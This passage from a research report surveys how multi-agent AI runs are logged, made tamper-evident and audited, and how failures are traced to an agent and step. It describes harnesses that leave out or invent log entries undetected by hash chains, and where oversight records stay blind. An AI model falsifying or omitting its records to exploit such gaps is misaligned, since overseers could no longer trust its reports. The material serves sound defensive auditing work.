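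### Signatures and outside custody

The software can sign the head with a private key, as the search company would sign a receipt. An agent without access to the key can't re-sign the log after altering it, but the manufacturer can because it controls the key.

*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) also points out that outsiders still have to trust the operator with any log that stays within the operator's own systems. To remove that need, the operator can regularly send the head to someone else. A timestamping service can sign it together with the time, or the operator can publish it in a public log or on a blockchain. None of these recipients needs to see the text.

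The less often the operator sends the head, the longer it can rewrite entries without anyone noticing. If the manufacturer sends the head at midnight, for example, it can rewrite that day's entries until then.

| Protection | What K could detect | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hash chain | An edit by someone who didn't recompute the later hashes | A complete rewrite |
| Manufacturer's signature | A change by anyone without the manufacturer's key | A rewrite that the manufacturer signs again |
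| Head and entry count held by an outside party | Any change to entries written before the party received them | Earlier changes, and false or missing entries |
| Separate record of the same events, kept by someone else | Events that the log left out or invented | Events that neither record covers |

### Two tools from 2026

Halo-record is an open-source Python package that writes each of an agent's tool calls, model calls and approvals to a hash-chained file. A customer can check the file without a key or the vendor's permission (Zorz, 2026, *Halo-record*). The records contain hashes and redacted summaries instead of the original values. The redaction matches common formats of secrets and personal data, so it could miss unusual ones.

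The package runs inside the agent's own program, so the operator could delete a day of records and rebuild the chain. Detecting this requires an outside witness that stores the chain's head and the number of records. The package's developer, Brian Kuan, plans to fund the work by selling a hosted witness service. He told Zorz that most adopters so far are engineers and security researchers trying out the package.

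*aiAuthZ* (2026) moves the recording out of the agent's program. A separate service decides whether an agent may use a tool and records each decision as a row in a hash chain. The agent's software holds neither the keys nor the rules. A checking function reports the first break in the chain and whether it is a gap in the numbering, a wrong link to the previous row or a changed row. An administrator could still rewrite the entire table, so the service also gives operators the head of the chain to store elsewhere. Like a tool gateway, the service would not show what the harness had put in Analyst's prompt.

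### False and missing entries

A hash chain can't show that an entry was true when the software wrote it. Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to the records of aider, a coding agent, and then made aider's harness write false records. In 14 runs the harness left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model hadn't produced. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

Gaps also occur by accident. SWE-agent, another coding agent, accepts only one tool call per turn. When a model sent several at once, the harness rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. With one of the models tested, it dropped replies for this or one other reason in 19 of 28 runs. Signing those records would not have filled the gaps.

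Dai and colleagues found the missing replies because their test environment kept a separate ledger of the traffic between the harness and the model and of the processes that ran. Comparing this ledger with the harness's own records shows which events the harness left out and which recorded events never happened. In the strictest test, they fixed the rules for the comparison before creating any of the records. The comparison caught 64 of 66 altered records and flagged none of the 84 unaltered ones.

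Readers without the ledger did much worse on a similar set of records. One language model flagged 49% of altered records and 5% of unaltered ones. Another flagged 85% of altered records but 42% of unaltered ones. People voting in groups of three flagged 37% of altered records and 10% of unaltered ones. The researchers ran the ledger themselves, so the results don't show how it would perform if an operator controlled both records and wanted to deceive.

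In K's case, a ledger of Analyst's model traffic would expose the false claim that Analyst had read *d*. It would also accurately record the newsletter's report of a fire, even though that report was false.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Yue Zhao, 2026) uses an invented firm to show that a valid chain can be incomplete. The firm claims that a person approves every email with an attachment that its agent sends outside the company. The agent's log is signed and chained, passes verification, and lists three such emails. The mail gateway recorded four from the agent's account. Either the agent or a person using its account sent the fourth, and the agent's log doesn't show which.

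Yue Zhao also proves a general limit, assuming that the agent and the team running it may leave actions out of their records but never invent them. Suppose every email had approval in one version of events, while another version has one extra, unapproved email that the agent left out of its log. The log is identical in both, so a method that reads only the log must give the same verdict on both and can never correctly confirm that every email had approval. Disproving the claim is easier, since it takes only one email in the gateway's record and a complete list of approvals that doesn't include it.

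Likewise, if the manufacturer claims that every rejection this quarter was based on two reports, an auditor can't confirm this from its log alone. The auditor could, however, compare the log with the rejection notices that a separately managed mail server sent to suppliers.

### The logging duties in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires logs for "high-risk" systems. These include systems for the uses listed in Annex III, such as screening job applicants, and certain safety components of products covered by the laws in Annex I. Buyer would probably fall outside both groups, because choosing between parts suppliers is not a listed use.

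- Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically over its lifetime. The events must help people to recognise risks and substantial modifications, and to monitor the system after its sale and during use.
- Article 19 requires the provider, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market, to keep these logs.
- Article 26 puts the same duty on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system.

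Both must keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, particularly data-protection law, provides otherwise.

These duties are not yet in force. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, moved the start to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. One stated reason is that technical standards were late. The amendment did not change the wording of the three articles. A system is exempt until its design changes significantly if its type and model were lawfully on the market before the relevant date.

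None of the three articles mentions hash chains or outside witnesses, and Yue Zhao points out that Article 12 doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim. Standards may add detail. In September 2026 an international standard for AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970, was at the final-draft stage, and a European one, prEN 18229-1, was awaiting approval.

The amendment also lets the EU's AI Office order companies to keep any data it considers necessary to check compliance. This power covers the systems that the Office supervises directly, mainly those whose provider also developed the underlying model.

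Keeping logs for six months may not be long enough to explain an agent's decision. If Analyst reused its note about K after eight months, the manufacturer could already have lawfully deleted the log of the run that produced the note.

### What vendors keep

Vendors hold many of the records and delete them on their own schedules. In 2025, for example, OpenAI by default kept API customers' prompts and outputs for up to 30 days to check for abuse. Vendors also offer some customers zero-retention contracts, under which they don't store prompts or outputs after answering.

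A zero-retention contract protects confidential data, but it also removes a possible second record. Dai and colleagues compared their ledger with a model provider's stored copy of every call, and the two matched exactly. A manufacturer with a zero-retention contract would have to keep its own prompts and would have no provider copy to prove them genuine.

In May 2025, a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve outputs that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had deleted, as evidence in a copyright case. But a court can't recover records that are already gone, so Losey, in *When AI Agents Go Rogue, the Logs Become Evidence*, urges companies not to wait for a lawsuit before saving the raw records, the details of the model and system, and the decisions people made.

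### Erasing content without breaking the chain

Suppose article *a* named the manager of K's factory, who now asks the manufacturer to erase her name. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to erasure, with exceptions for data that an organisation needs for legal claims or has a legal duty to keep. Data-protection law takes precedence over the AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs, and the amended Act still leaves the GDPR intact apart from two specified provisions. A company therefore can't refuse every erasure request by citing its logging duty, and has to consider whether it needs the name in that particular record.

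Deleting a person's name from a chained entry would change the entry's hash and make the log look altered. aiAuthZ avoids this by calculating each entry's hash from a hash of the content instead of the content itself. When the retention period ends, the software clears the encrypted content, marks the entry as redacted and adds a new entry recording the redaction. The chain still verifies, and an auditor can still see what was decided. Outside storage that prevents deletion should hold only hashes, since nobody could erase a name from it.

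A hash can still reveal short pieces of personal data. There are ten billion possible ten-digit phone numbers, and a graphics card can hash billions of guesses per second, so anyone who has a phone number's hash can quickly find the number. To prevent this, the software can add a long random value to the text before hashing it, and delete that value when it deletes the text.

With that fix, an investigator who doesn't have the random value can no longer match the hash to the newspaper's own copy of *a*. An operator might therefore use random values for names and phone numbers but plain hashes for published documents. Even a plain hash may count as personal data if someone can connect it to a person.

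### Keeping trade secrets while proving a record

Logs can also contain trade secrets, such as prompts and other suppliers' prices. Providers of high-risk systems must keep logs even when they contain such secrets. Authorities can request the logs, but the AI Act requires the authorities to protect confidential business information.

If the manufacturer had a dispute with K, it could reveal one entry and use a Merkle tree to prove that the entry belongs to the log. The software hashes each entry, then combines the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, repeating this until one hash remains. The operator gives that last hash to an outside party. To prove that an entry belongs to the log, the operator reveals the entry and one other hash from each level of the tree, which is about 20 hashes for a log of a million entries. *NovaFabric* (2026) uses this kind of log, along with a signature and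 a trusted timestamp for each agent run.

The manufacturer could still reveal only the entries that help its case. Wang and colleagues suggest protecting the structure of a trace (its nodes, edges and order) without disclosing its contents. K could then see that Analyst's writing step had used two items and that the manufacturer had shown only one, but not what the other item contained or whether it justified the rejection.

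## Cutting a dependency graph down to a readable size

Even a complete and unaltered record may be too large for anyone to read. Security investigators had this problem long before AI agents existed. When a computer behaves strangely, they search its log of programs, files and network connections to find how an attacker got in. One day's log can hold more than a million events.

### Following a log backwards

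Inam, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, a survey of research on these logs, credit a tool called BackTracker with the first use of provenance to investigate break-ins. BackTracker, which dates from 2003, starts from something suspicious, such as an altered file, and looks for every earlier event that could have affected it. Its events include a program reading a file or starting another program, but the method also works on messages between agents. Suppose Analyst handles suppliers L and M in the same run as K:

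```
1  a report on supplier L reaches Analyst
2  the memory note c reaches Analyst
3  the newsletter b reaches Analyst
4  Analyst writes the risk note on K
5  a report on supplier M reaches Analyst
6  the risk note reaches Buyer
7  Buyer rejects K
```

The search reads the log once, from the last event to the first.

1. The graph starts with the rejection. Buyer made it at event 7, so Buyer joins the graph with a time limit of 7. Later events can't have affected the rejection.
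2. The risk note reached Buyer at event 6, within the limit, so the note joins with a limit of 6.
3. Event 5 affected Analyst, which isn't in the graph yet, so the search skips it.
4. Analyst wrote the note at event 4 and joins with a limit of 4.
5. Events 3, 2 and 1 all reached Analyst before then, so *b*, *c* and the report on L join.

Reading backwards excludes M's report, which arrived after Analyst wrote the note. It keeps L's report, which arrived earlier but had nothing to do with K. *ProGQL* (2025), which presents a query system for attack investigations, attributes the excessive size of provenance graphs mainly to this reliance on the order of events.

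BackTracker's developers tested it on a computer they had left open to real attackers. For one attack, it reduced a day's log of 1.2 million events to a graph of 9,825 events and 5,281 objects, still too many to read. They then hid files that programs had only read, small helper programs, and four files, such as the history of typed commands, that linked unrelated activity, which left 28 events and 24 objects.

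Hiding a shared file can also remove the only path back to the attacker. A memory store links an agent's runs in much the same way, and hiding it from K's graph would remove *c*.

### One program with hundreds of possible sources

An operating system's log records what a program read and wrote, but not which inputs it used for which outputs. This matters little for a program that does one small job and exits. But a web browser may stay open for weeks, and every file it saves could depend on everything it has received so far, so a backward search that reaches the browser continues into all of its earlier inputs. Dependency explosion is the growth of a graph in this way until almost everything appears to depend on almost everything else.

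*High Accuracy Attack Provenance via Binary-based Execution Partition* (Lee, Zhang and Xu, 2013) describes a staged example in which a user with a mail program and Firefox open viewed 14 emails and visited 11 websites over 29 minutes. One email contained a link to a malicious file. Tracing back from that file led to Firefox and from there to 225 network connections, only one of which had delivered the file. The mail program was linked to every email in the same way. Picking the connection closest in time would have wrongly identified Google as the source.

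### Splitting a program into units of work

Lee and colleagues noticed that long-running programs spend most of their time in loops, and that each round of a loop usually handles one input, such as an email or a web request. All 94 programs they examined had this structure. Their tool, BEEP, finds the loops by running a program on sample work. It then adds code that logs the start of each round and any use of memory that passes work between rounds.

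In the staged attack, this cut the graph from 354 edges to 23 and still connected the email to the malicious file. Across three cases, the graphs were 40.93 times smaller on average. BEEP slowed programs by less than 1.4% and made the log about 12% larger.

The record of work passing between rounds is essential because Firefox saves files in a separate part of the program. An older method, which started a new unit at each network read, lost the path to the email. BEEP could make a similar mistake if a particular connection never occurred in its sample runs. BEEP also has to modify the programs, which Hassan, Guo and colleagues (2019), in *NODOZE*, consider impractical in large companies that run commercial software. Inam and colleagues point out that an attacker who controls a modified program can falsify the boundaries between units.

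### Deleting and merging events

Other methods leave the programs alone and shrink the log. Some delete records of activity that seldom matters, such as the use of temporary files that a program creates and soon discards. Others merge repeated events. If a program reads a file a hundred times and nothing changes the file in between, one record of the read is enough. The most aggressive methods delete any link that a search doesn't need to reach the same files and programs.

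Inam and colleagues rebuilt eight such methods and tested them on four sets of logs from simulated attacks. The strongest removed 87.3% of the data. All eight together removed only 90.7%, because they mostly deleted the same events. Results also depended on what the computer had been doing, with the aggressive methods removing over 90% of one set of logs and under 60% of another.

Adding ordinary file compression to the eight methods shrank the logs much further, by a factor of 185 in total, so a company that could previously keep three days of logs could keep a year and a half. In a separate test, searching compressed logs took about 1,450 times as long because the computer had to unpack them first.

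Smaller logs can hide attacks. On one of the four sets, Inam and colleagues ran DeepLog, a program that looks for unusual sequences of events in short stretches of a log.

| Treatment of the log | Share removed | Attack stretches found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 27 of 31 | 24 |
| Delete temporary-file activity | 9% | 27 of 31 | 24 |
| Merge exact repeats | 22% | 25 of 31 | 29 |
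| Also merge bursts of activity | 37% | 25 of 31 | 29 |
| Merge similar file activity | 61% | 23 of 30 | 47 |
| Keep only links needed to search both ways | 90% | 4 of 28 | 63 |
| Keep only links needed to search backwards | 92% | 4 of 28 | 78 |

Two other detectors still identified the attack in the most reduced logs, though less clearly. A person might also cope better than DeepLog, which learns from patterns of events that the reduction disturbs, but would still lose information. Suppose Buyer had read *c* directly as well as through Analyst's risk note. An aggressive method could delete the direct link, since a search would still reach *c* through the note. The investigator would then see that *c* was involved but not that Buyer had read it directly.

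### Ranking paths by rarity

An investigator can look at the most unusual events first instead of deleting any. Hassan and colleagues' tool, NoDoze, counts how often each kind of event has happened in a company. It gives rare events high scores, combines the scores along each path through the graph, and shows the highest-scoring paths. For example, a support technician's diagnostic script and malware may both open an unusual connection, but the events before and after the malware's connection are much rarer.

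The researchers tested NoDoze on 364 alerts from 191 computers at NEC Labs America. Fifty alerts came from attacks they had staged, and 314 were false. NoDoze removed 84% of the false alerts and kept all 50 real ones. However, the researchers already knew which alerts were real when they chose the threshold score for separating them from false ones, so NoDoze might do worse on new alerts. About 50 false alerts remained, as many as the real ones, and real attacks are normally much rarer than in this test.

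For the WannaCry ransomware, NoDoze reduced the graph from 5,948 nodes to 19. In nine of the ten cases where the researchers knew the full path of the attack, it kept every link between a program and another program it started. In the remaining case it kept 88% of these links and 84% of the data-flow links, partly because the attack's path was longer than the limit the researchers had set. NoDoze also kept some harmless connections because they were rare.

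The method depends on the attacker doing something unusual. Inam and colleagues note that attackers can avoid this by using ordinary programs already on the computer. Honest mistakes are even less likely to stand out. Reading a news article and saving a note are everyday events for Analyst, so ranking by rarity would probably put the path from K's rejection to *a* towards the bottom.

### Following values through a program

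Fine-grained taint tracking marks each input and follows the marks through memory as the program copies and combines values. In the Firefox case, a perfect tracker would connect the malicious file to one network connection instead of 225. Tracking every instruction slows a program considerably, so some tools record enough of the run to repeat it exactly, then track the marks during the replay. According to Inam and colleagues, this also lets analysts choose the level of detail after an attack.

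Taint tracking can miss information that affects a decision without being copied. If a program writes "reject" whenever a field contains "fire", none of the field is copied into the output. A tracker that also marks outputs that depend on such decisions soon marks far too much, and in a language model it would mark nearly everything.

### The burden on analysts

Oliver, Batta and colleagues (2024), most of whom work for the software company Broadcom, report in *Carbon Filter* that analysts spend more than half their time reviewing false alerts, and that judging one alert from its provenance can take a computer over a minute. Hassan and colleagues cite a survey in which most organisations received 17,000 alerts a week. At a minute each, a computer handling them one at a time would need 283 hours, more than the 168 in a week.

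Dong, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Are we there yet?*, interviewed ten managers at companies that make or use detection software. All ten considered tools with provenance graphs more effective than conventional ones, mainly because the graphs make alerts easier to understand, but most saw the operating cost, including analysts' labour, as the main obstacle. One common log collector could slow programs by up to 821%. Dong and colleagues also found a trade-off in the research. Some tools raise fewer false alarms but give the analyst a huge graph for each alarm, while others produce small graphs but many false alarms.

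Smaller graphs should save analysts time, but there is little direct evidence of how much. Hassan and colleagues estimated a saving of more than 90 hours a week by assuming that each false alert takes 20 minutes, rather than by timing analysts. Inam and colleagues call for experiments with working analysts to settle the question.

Newer research hasn't solved dependency explosion, which *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (2026) still describes as a recurring challenge. *SherAgent* (2026) points to the opposite failure, in which a search stops because the log is missing a program or a connection. Cutting too much from a graph can create the same kind of gap.

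### An agent's context as a long-running program

An agent's context window plays the part of the browser. Because the harness usually resends the whole conversation with each model call, step 2 can depend on step 1, step 3 on steps 1 and 2, and so on. The number of possible dependencies among *n* steps is

0 + 1 + 2 + … + (*n* − 1) = *n*(*n* − 1)/2.

An agent that takes 200 steps in a single context has 19,900 possible dependencies, since each step can depend on any earlier one. If the same work is split into 20 tasks of 10 steps, and each task starts with an empty context, each task has 45. The total is 900, plus any hand-offs between tasks.

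Software can store the 19,900 dependencies in 200 entries, without losing any of them, by recording when each result entered and left the context. The investigator still has to consider 199 possible sources for the last step.

Running tasks in separate contexts reduces the number of sources, but dividing one agent's log into tasks afterwards does not. If Analyst handles L and K in one conversation, the model may use L's report when it writes about K, even if an investigator later splits the log between them. Starting a new context for K prevents this because the model no longer has L's report.

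Hand-offs undo part of the gain. If each of the 20 tasks received a summary from every earlier task, there would be 190 hand-offs and 1,090 possible links in total. Passing each summary only to the next task reduces the hand-offs to 19, but a backward search from the last step would still reach all 199 earlier steps, because a summary may depend on everything in the task that produced it. However, the investigator can check the short summary at each boundary. If a summary contains nothing relevant to K, the tasks before it are an unpromising place to look.

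Memory also carries information across the boundaries. A new context for K would not have kept out *c*, which Analyst loaded from an earlier run. The manufacturer would need to log memory reads as hand-offs too.

Isolation may cause the model to miss connections between tasks. The fire in article *a* actually happened at another firm. If that firm was L, an Analyst that had both files might have noticed the mix-up.

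Wang and colleagues propose deriving a smaller view of a large graph, without changing how the agents work. The view keeps the evidence for and against each claim and drops the edges that only describe how the run proceeded. It adds a "candidate" link where content could have passed from a source to a claim but nobody has recorded whether the source supports the claim. For K, this would show the reports and the claim of a fire without the searches and model calls between them. Different runs can produce the same view, so an investigator who wants to know how the error spread still needs the full graph.

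### Labels that follow data through a run

Labels from information-flow control can narrow the graph while the agents run. In CaMeL, a system designed to protect agents from malicious instructions in outside text, K's review might work as follows.

1. A model that sees only the manufacturer's request writes a short program. The program searches for reports on K, extracts any disruption from each, and counts them.
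2. A second model, which can't use tools, reads the newsletter and returns a value in a fixed format, such as "fire".
3. An interpreter runs the program and attaches the sources of each value to it. Before the program uses a tool, the interpreter checks whether the company's rules allow those sources to affect that action.

Ordinary code does the counting, so only the second model's reading of each report remains opaque, and that model's context holds one report instead of the whole run.

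Fides, the system described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, keeps a conventional agent but can store a tool result in a variable whose contents the main model doesn't see. The model can still pass the variable to another tool, and the result's label spreads to the rest of the conversation only if the model reads the result.

These restrictions prevent some useful work. CaMeL's developers reported that it completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday jobs such as managing email, compared with 84% for an agent without the protection. These figures don't measure how much easier the provenance is to read.

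Wang and colleagues count CaMeL as peer-reviewed and Fides as a preprint. They also list two systems from 2026, Agent-Sentry and NeuroTaint, among the unreviewed work on controlling agents and auditing information flow, and advise more caution about conclusions in those areas.

The label creep that *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* measured can be fast in a long conversation. Suppose each step independently has a 5% chance of bringing in outside text, which adds a label that then stays. The chance that the context is still unlabeled at step *k* is 0.95^*k*. On average, about 181 steps of a single 200-step run would carry the label, compared with about 48 if those steps were split into 20 separate 10-step tasks that exchange nothing.

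A single label for "outside text" is enough to block a payment, but it doesn't help an investigator tell the newsletter from any other web page. A label that lists each source is more informative, but by the last step of a long run it could list nearly every source the agent had read. The investigator would then still have to remove inputs and rerun the step to find which ones mattered.

Dropping a label when little information can pass through can limit the spread. A second model might read the newsletter and answer only "yes" or "no" to whether it reports a fire. A security team could reasonably treat that answer as safe, since one word can't carry a hidden command. But a false "yes" would still be enough for Buyer to count another report against K, so the record should keep the newsletter's identifier even after the security label is dropped.

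## Tracing a failure back to an agent and a step

A smaller graph leaves fewer steps to check but doesn't show which one caused the failure. Failure attribution uses the trace of a failed run to identify the responsible agent and the decisive step, where that agent's action settled the outcome. Researchers define "decisive" differently, and the definition may change which agent an investigator blames.

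### Two definitions of the decisive step

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, call an error decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success. The correction leaves earlier steps alone and lets later ones change in response. If several errors qualify, the earliest one counts:

*t*₁ = min{*t* : correcting step *t* reverses the failure}.

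Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, look for the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable:

*t*₂ = min{*t* : every feasible continuation after step *t* fails}.

The definitions disagree when an agent makes a mistake that another agent was supposed to catch. Suppose the manufacturer had told Buyer to check that two reports were independent before counting both. With the same step numbers as in the earlier trace, K's run would be:

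```
s4  Scout's search returns the newsletter b
s6  Analyst loads the memory note c
s7  Analyst lists b and c as two reports of a fire
s9  Buyer counts both without checking and rejects K
```

Under the first definition, the decisive step is s7. If Analyst had noted that both reports came from one article, Buyer would have counted one report and kept K. Under the second, the decisive step is s9, because checking was Buyer's job and so the run could still recover after s7. Chen and colleagues give a similar example, in which they hold a verifier responsible for failing to catch a fact that another agent had invented two steps earlier.

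Applying either definition requires a judgment that the trace doesn't contain. The first depends on what counts as a mistake. If an investigator faults Scout's search query because a better one would have brought the delivery record *d* into the top ten, the decisive step moves back to s3. The second depends on who was supposed to check what. Without the instruction to Buyer, it would also select s7. The first definition is more useful for finding where an error entered, and the second for finding which safeguard failed.

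### The Who&When study

Zhang and colleagues built the first widely used test of failure attribution, a set of 184 labelled logs called Who&When. In each log, agents failed to answer a question that required web research and reasoning. CaptainAgent, a program that assembles a team of agents for each question, produced 126 of the logs, each at most 10 steps long. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a fixed team of five agents, and are up to 130 steps long.

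Three experts divided up the logs. For each log, they named an agent, a step and a reason, and marked whether they were certain. They then discussed the uncertain cases until everyone agreed, and reviewed one another's labels. The work took 84 hours, or nearly half an hour per log.

The experts read the logs but didn't rerun any with the error corrected. Their guidelines also differ from the formal definition, which is based on the earliest mistake whose correction would have saved the run. When several agents made mistakes, the experts were to choose the most serious one, which may not be the one that meets that definition.

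Zhang and colleagues then asked a language model, GPT-4o, to find the labelled agent and step in three ways.

- In the all-at-once method, the model reads the whole log and names an agent and a step.
- In the step-by-step method, it reads the log from the start and stops at the first step that it considers a mistake.
- In binary search, it decides which half of the log contains the error, then halves that part again until one step remains.

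The table shows the results when the model didn't know the correct answer to the original question.

| Method | Right agent, CaptainAgent | Right agent, Magentic-One | Right step, CaptainAgent | Right step, Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1% | 12.0% | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| All at once | 51.1% | 53.4% | 13.5% | 3.5% |
| Step by step | 26.0% | 32.8% | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| Binary search | 30.1% | 36.2% | 16.6% | 6.9% |

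Reading the whole log worked best for finding the responsible agent, but on the short CaptainAgent logs all three methods were worse than chance at finding the decisive step. When given the correct answer, the step-by-step method found that step in 25.5% of those logs. On the longest Magentic-One logs, those with 93 steps or more, all three methods found almost no decisive steps.

The methods were more useful for spotting patterns across many logs. They were often wrong about individual Magentic-One runs, but all three correctly identified the agent that operates the web browser as the one that caused the most failures. A company with many failed runs could use the number of failures attributed to each agent to decide which one to examine first.

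### What full traces add

The Who&When logs contain what each agent wrote but not the full input it received. Chen and colleagues estimate that this makes it impossible to reliably attribute the failure in at least 21% of them. In K's case, an investigator with only the outputs would see a risk note citing two reports, but couldn't tell whether Analyst had received both or invented one.

Chen and colleagues' test set, TraceElephant, has 220 failed runs from CaptainAgent, Magentic-One and SWE-agent. It includes the input to every model call, the agents' instructions and tools, and the design of the system. Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4o tools for opening individual steps and told it the correct answer or, for coding tasks, the test results. GPT-4o found the right agent in 66% of runs and the right step in 30% when it had full traces, compared with 54% and 17% when it had only the outputs.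 The paper's headline improvement of 76% is the relative increase from 17% to 30%.

Early mistakes remained hard to find. When the labelled step fell in the first third of a Magentic-One run, the model found it 8% of the time, compared with 52% when it fell in the last third. Chen and colleagues suggest that a bad plan may have no visible effect until later steps fail, whereas late errors tend to leave clear evidence nearby.

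In a further test, the model proposed up to three candidate steps, and the researchers reran the system from each one with a correction. This raised step accuracy only from 30.3% to 33.3%. They observed only three steps after each correction, so they couldn't tell whether the whole task would have succeeded.

### Building a graph before choosing a step

In *DCFA*, a model lists possible mistakes in a run, then draws a dependency graph that connects two steps if the earlier one seems both necessary and sufficient for the later one. It uses the graph to propose a decisive step. A second model examines the steps connected to that proposal and estimates how far correcting each one would move the final answer towards the right one. The method relies on the models' judgments and doesn't rerun any agents.

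On Who&When, averaged over six models, DCFA found the right step in 44.8% of CaptainAgent logs and 20.7% of Magentic-One logs. ECHO, the best of five other methods, averaged 32.3% and 16.7%. On the CaptainAgent logs, the check of connected steps added only about 2 percentage points, so most of the gain came from the graph. On the longer Magentic-One logs, the check added about 3.5 points of the 4-point lead, so the graph alone barely beat ECHO. The check also increased DCFA's running time from 32 seconds to about 300 seconds per log.

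Newer models still need such structure. In the same experiments, GPT-5 found the right step in 15.9% and 3.4% of logs when it read each log all at once, and in 47.6% and 24.1% with DCFA. But DCFA needs the correct answer to the original task, which an investigator may not have. The manufacturer could apply it to K only after learning that K should have stayed on the list.

*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026), published a month later, describes EMFA, a method that doesn't need the answer.

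1. It finds the step where the failure became visible, such as a wrong final answer.
2. It works out which steps used information from which others, and follows these links back from the failure.
3. A model reads the linked steps in order and marks where an error entered, where agents passed it on and where someone corrected it.
4. Separately, the model looks for loops in which agents repeat an action without making progress.
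5. Each of these two analyses supplies at most two candidates. The model then judges which repair would have prevented the failure.

Using GPT-4o, EMFA found the right step in 50.0% of CaptainAgent logs and 32.8% of Magentic-One logs. CHIEF, the previous best in a comparison that didn't include DCFA, had reached 45.6% and 29.3%. When Liao and colleagues replaced EMFA's third and fourth stages with a direct request for candidates, accuracy fell to 29.4% and 19.0%, so much of EMFA's accuracy comes from the analyses in those stages. EMFA was less accurate with three newer open-weight models, which found the right step in about 40% of CaptainAgent logs and between 25% and 29% of Magentic-One logs.

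Other researchers train a model specially for the task. *ReCast* (2026) trains one to rank the steps of a run by how likely each is to have caused the failure. The top-ranked step was correct in 35.7% of TraceElephant's CaptainAgent runs and 27.0% of its Magentic-One runs, but in 84.1% of runs on another test set, AFTraj-2K, so a score on one test set is a poor guide to performance on another.

### Labels that people dispute

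The accuracy figures measure agreement with human labels, which are uncertain. The Who&When experts marked between 15% and 30% of their first labels as uncertain. For TraceElephant, Chen and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance, to measure agreement between annotators before discussion. It was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step. They say they divided the runs among three annotators in the first round, so it isn't clear how many runs had more than one annotator.

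Discussion among annotators produces a single label but doesn't prove the other candidates wrong. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* and the Who&When study would also label some of the same runs differently because their definitions differ. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) instead accepts several perspectives on a failure and records the annotators' reasons, so that a test can assess a method's reasoning as well as its choice of step.

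Some tests give credit for a step near the labelled one. In one comparison in *DeFA* (2026), the step-by-step method found the exact step in 27.2% of Who&When logs and came within three steps in 60.9%. Crediting near misses makes sense if an investigator will read the surrounding text anyway, but more than two-thirds of those logs have at most 10 steps, and a guess with a margin of three steps on either side can cover seven steps. Zhang and colleagues therefore left the short logs out of their own test of near misses.

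### Failures with several causes

Under the first definition, a failure may have no decisive step. Suppose three steps each wrongly added a report of a fire to K's file. Buyer needs only two such reports to reject K, so correcting any one step would still leave K rejected.

In such cases, DCFA chooses the step whose correction reduces the failure most. It estimates this by correcting the steps in order and crediting each one with the improvement it adds. For K, correcting the first step would change nothing. Correcting the second as well would leave one report and save K, so the second step would get all the credit, although all three contributed equally.

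In a real log from Who&When, agents had to find a missing character in a short program. One agent retrieved incomplete definitions of the programming language, another passed them on without checking them, and a third made up a solution. DCFA chose the third agent's step, as the label does, because the model judged that correcting either earlier step wouldn't have fully solved the problem. Someone trying to improve the system would still want to know about the incomplete definitions.

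*ASCon* (2026) defines the answer as a set that can include several faulty agents, each with its own steps and types of failure. This suits an investigation better than forcing a choice among them, although more complete labels take longer to produce.

### Small and artificial tests

With only 58 Magentic-One logs, a few cases can decide which method looks best. EMFA leads CHIEF on those logs by 3.45 percentage points, or two logs.

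Larger sets usually contain failures that researchers created on purpose. According to *CatchBench* (2026), Who&When Pro has 12,326 runs with errors inserted at known points. Inserting them makes the labels more certain, but inserted errors may be easier to recognise than natural ones. *BLADE* (2026) had to remove data left over from building the set because it revealed where the errors were. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves out the set's single-agent runs because methods already attribute nearly all of their failures correctly.

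A method can also guess the labeled step from its position in the run. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) studied an agent that handles airline and retail customers. The final state of a database shows whether each run succeeded, so they could replay every failed run and look for the first action that made the right result impossible. Only 66 of 596 failures had such an action. In most of the others, the agent had stopped too early or handed the customer to a person.

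By convention, the label for such a failure is the point where the agent gave up, which is usually near the end. A rule that always chose the last step, without reading anything, was therefore right 67% to 96% of the time on their data. On the failures with a confirmed decisive step, it did little better than chance. Naagarajan and Streif propose reporting how far a method beats the best rule of this kind:

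gain = accuracy of the method − accuracy of the best position-only rule.

After this correction, several published systems still showed a clear advantage, but the methods that Naagarajan and Streif tested on give-up failures showed none. The best position to guess also varies between systems. In TraceElephant, the labelled steps for Magentic-One and SWE-agent cluster near the start, so guessing an early step might do well there.

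### Models as judges

Most of these methods ask a language model what would have happened after a correction. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) states that its judge only approximates that outcome by reading the log. A plausible account of how Analyst's note misled Buyer could be wrong, because Buyer's model might have rejected K even if the note had been corrected.

A judge can also identify the right agent but the wrong step. In *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), GPT-4o read each Magentic-One log all at once and named the right agent in 59.8% of them but the right step in only 6.9%. If the manufacturer rewrote Analyst's instructions based on such a verdict, it might change the wrong part.

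Models may even struggle to tell whether a run failed. Naagarajan and Streif asked a model to judge 660 customer-service runs, of which 64 had succeeded. It called 99% of them failures, and its stated confidence distinguished successful runs from failed ones no better than chance.

Published scores are also hard to check. Chen and colleagues tried to rebuild four earlier methods, including ECHO, whose developers had not released working code, and couldn't match the reported results.

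### No test of the whole chain

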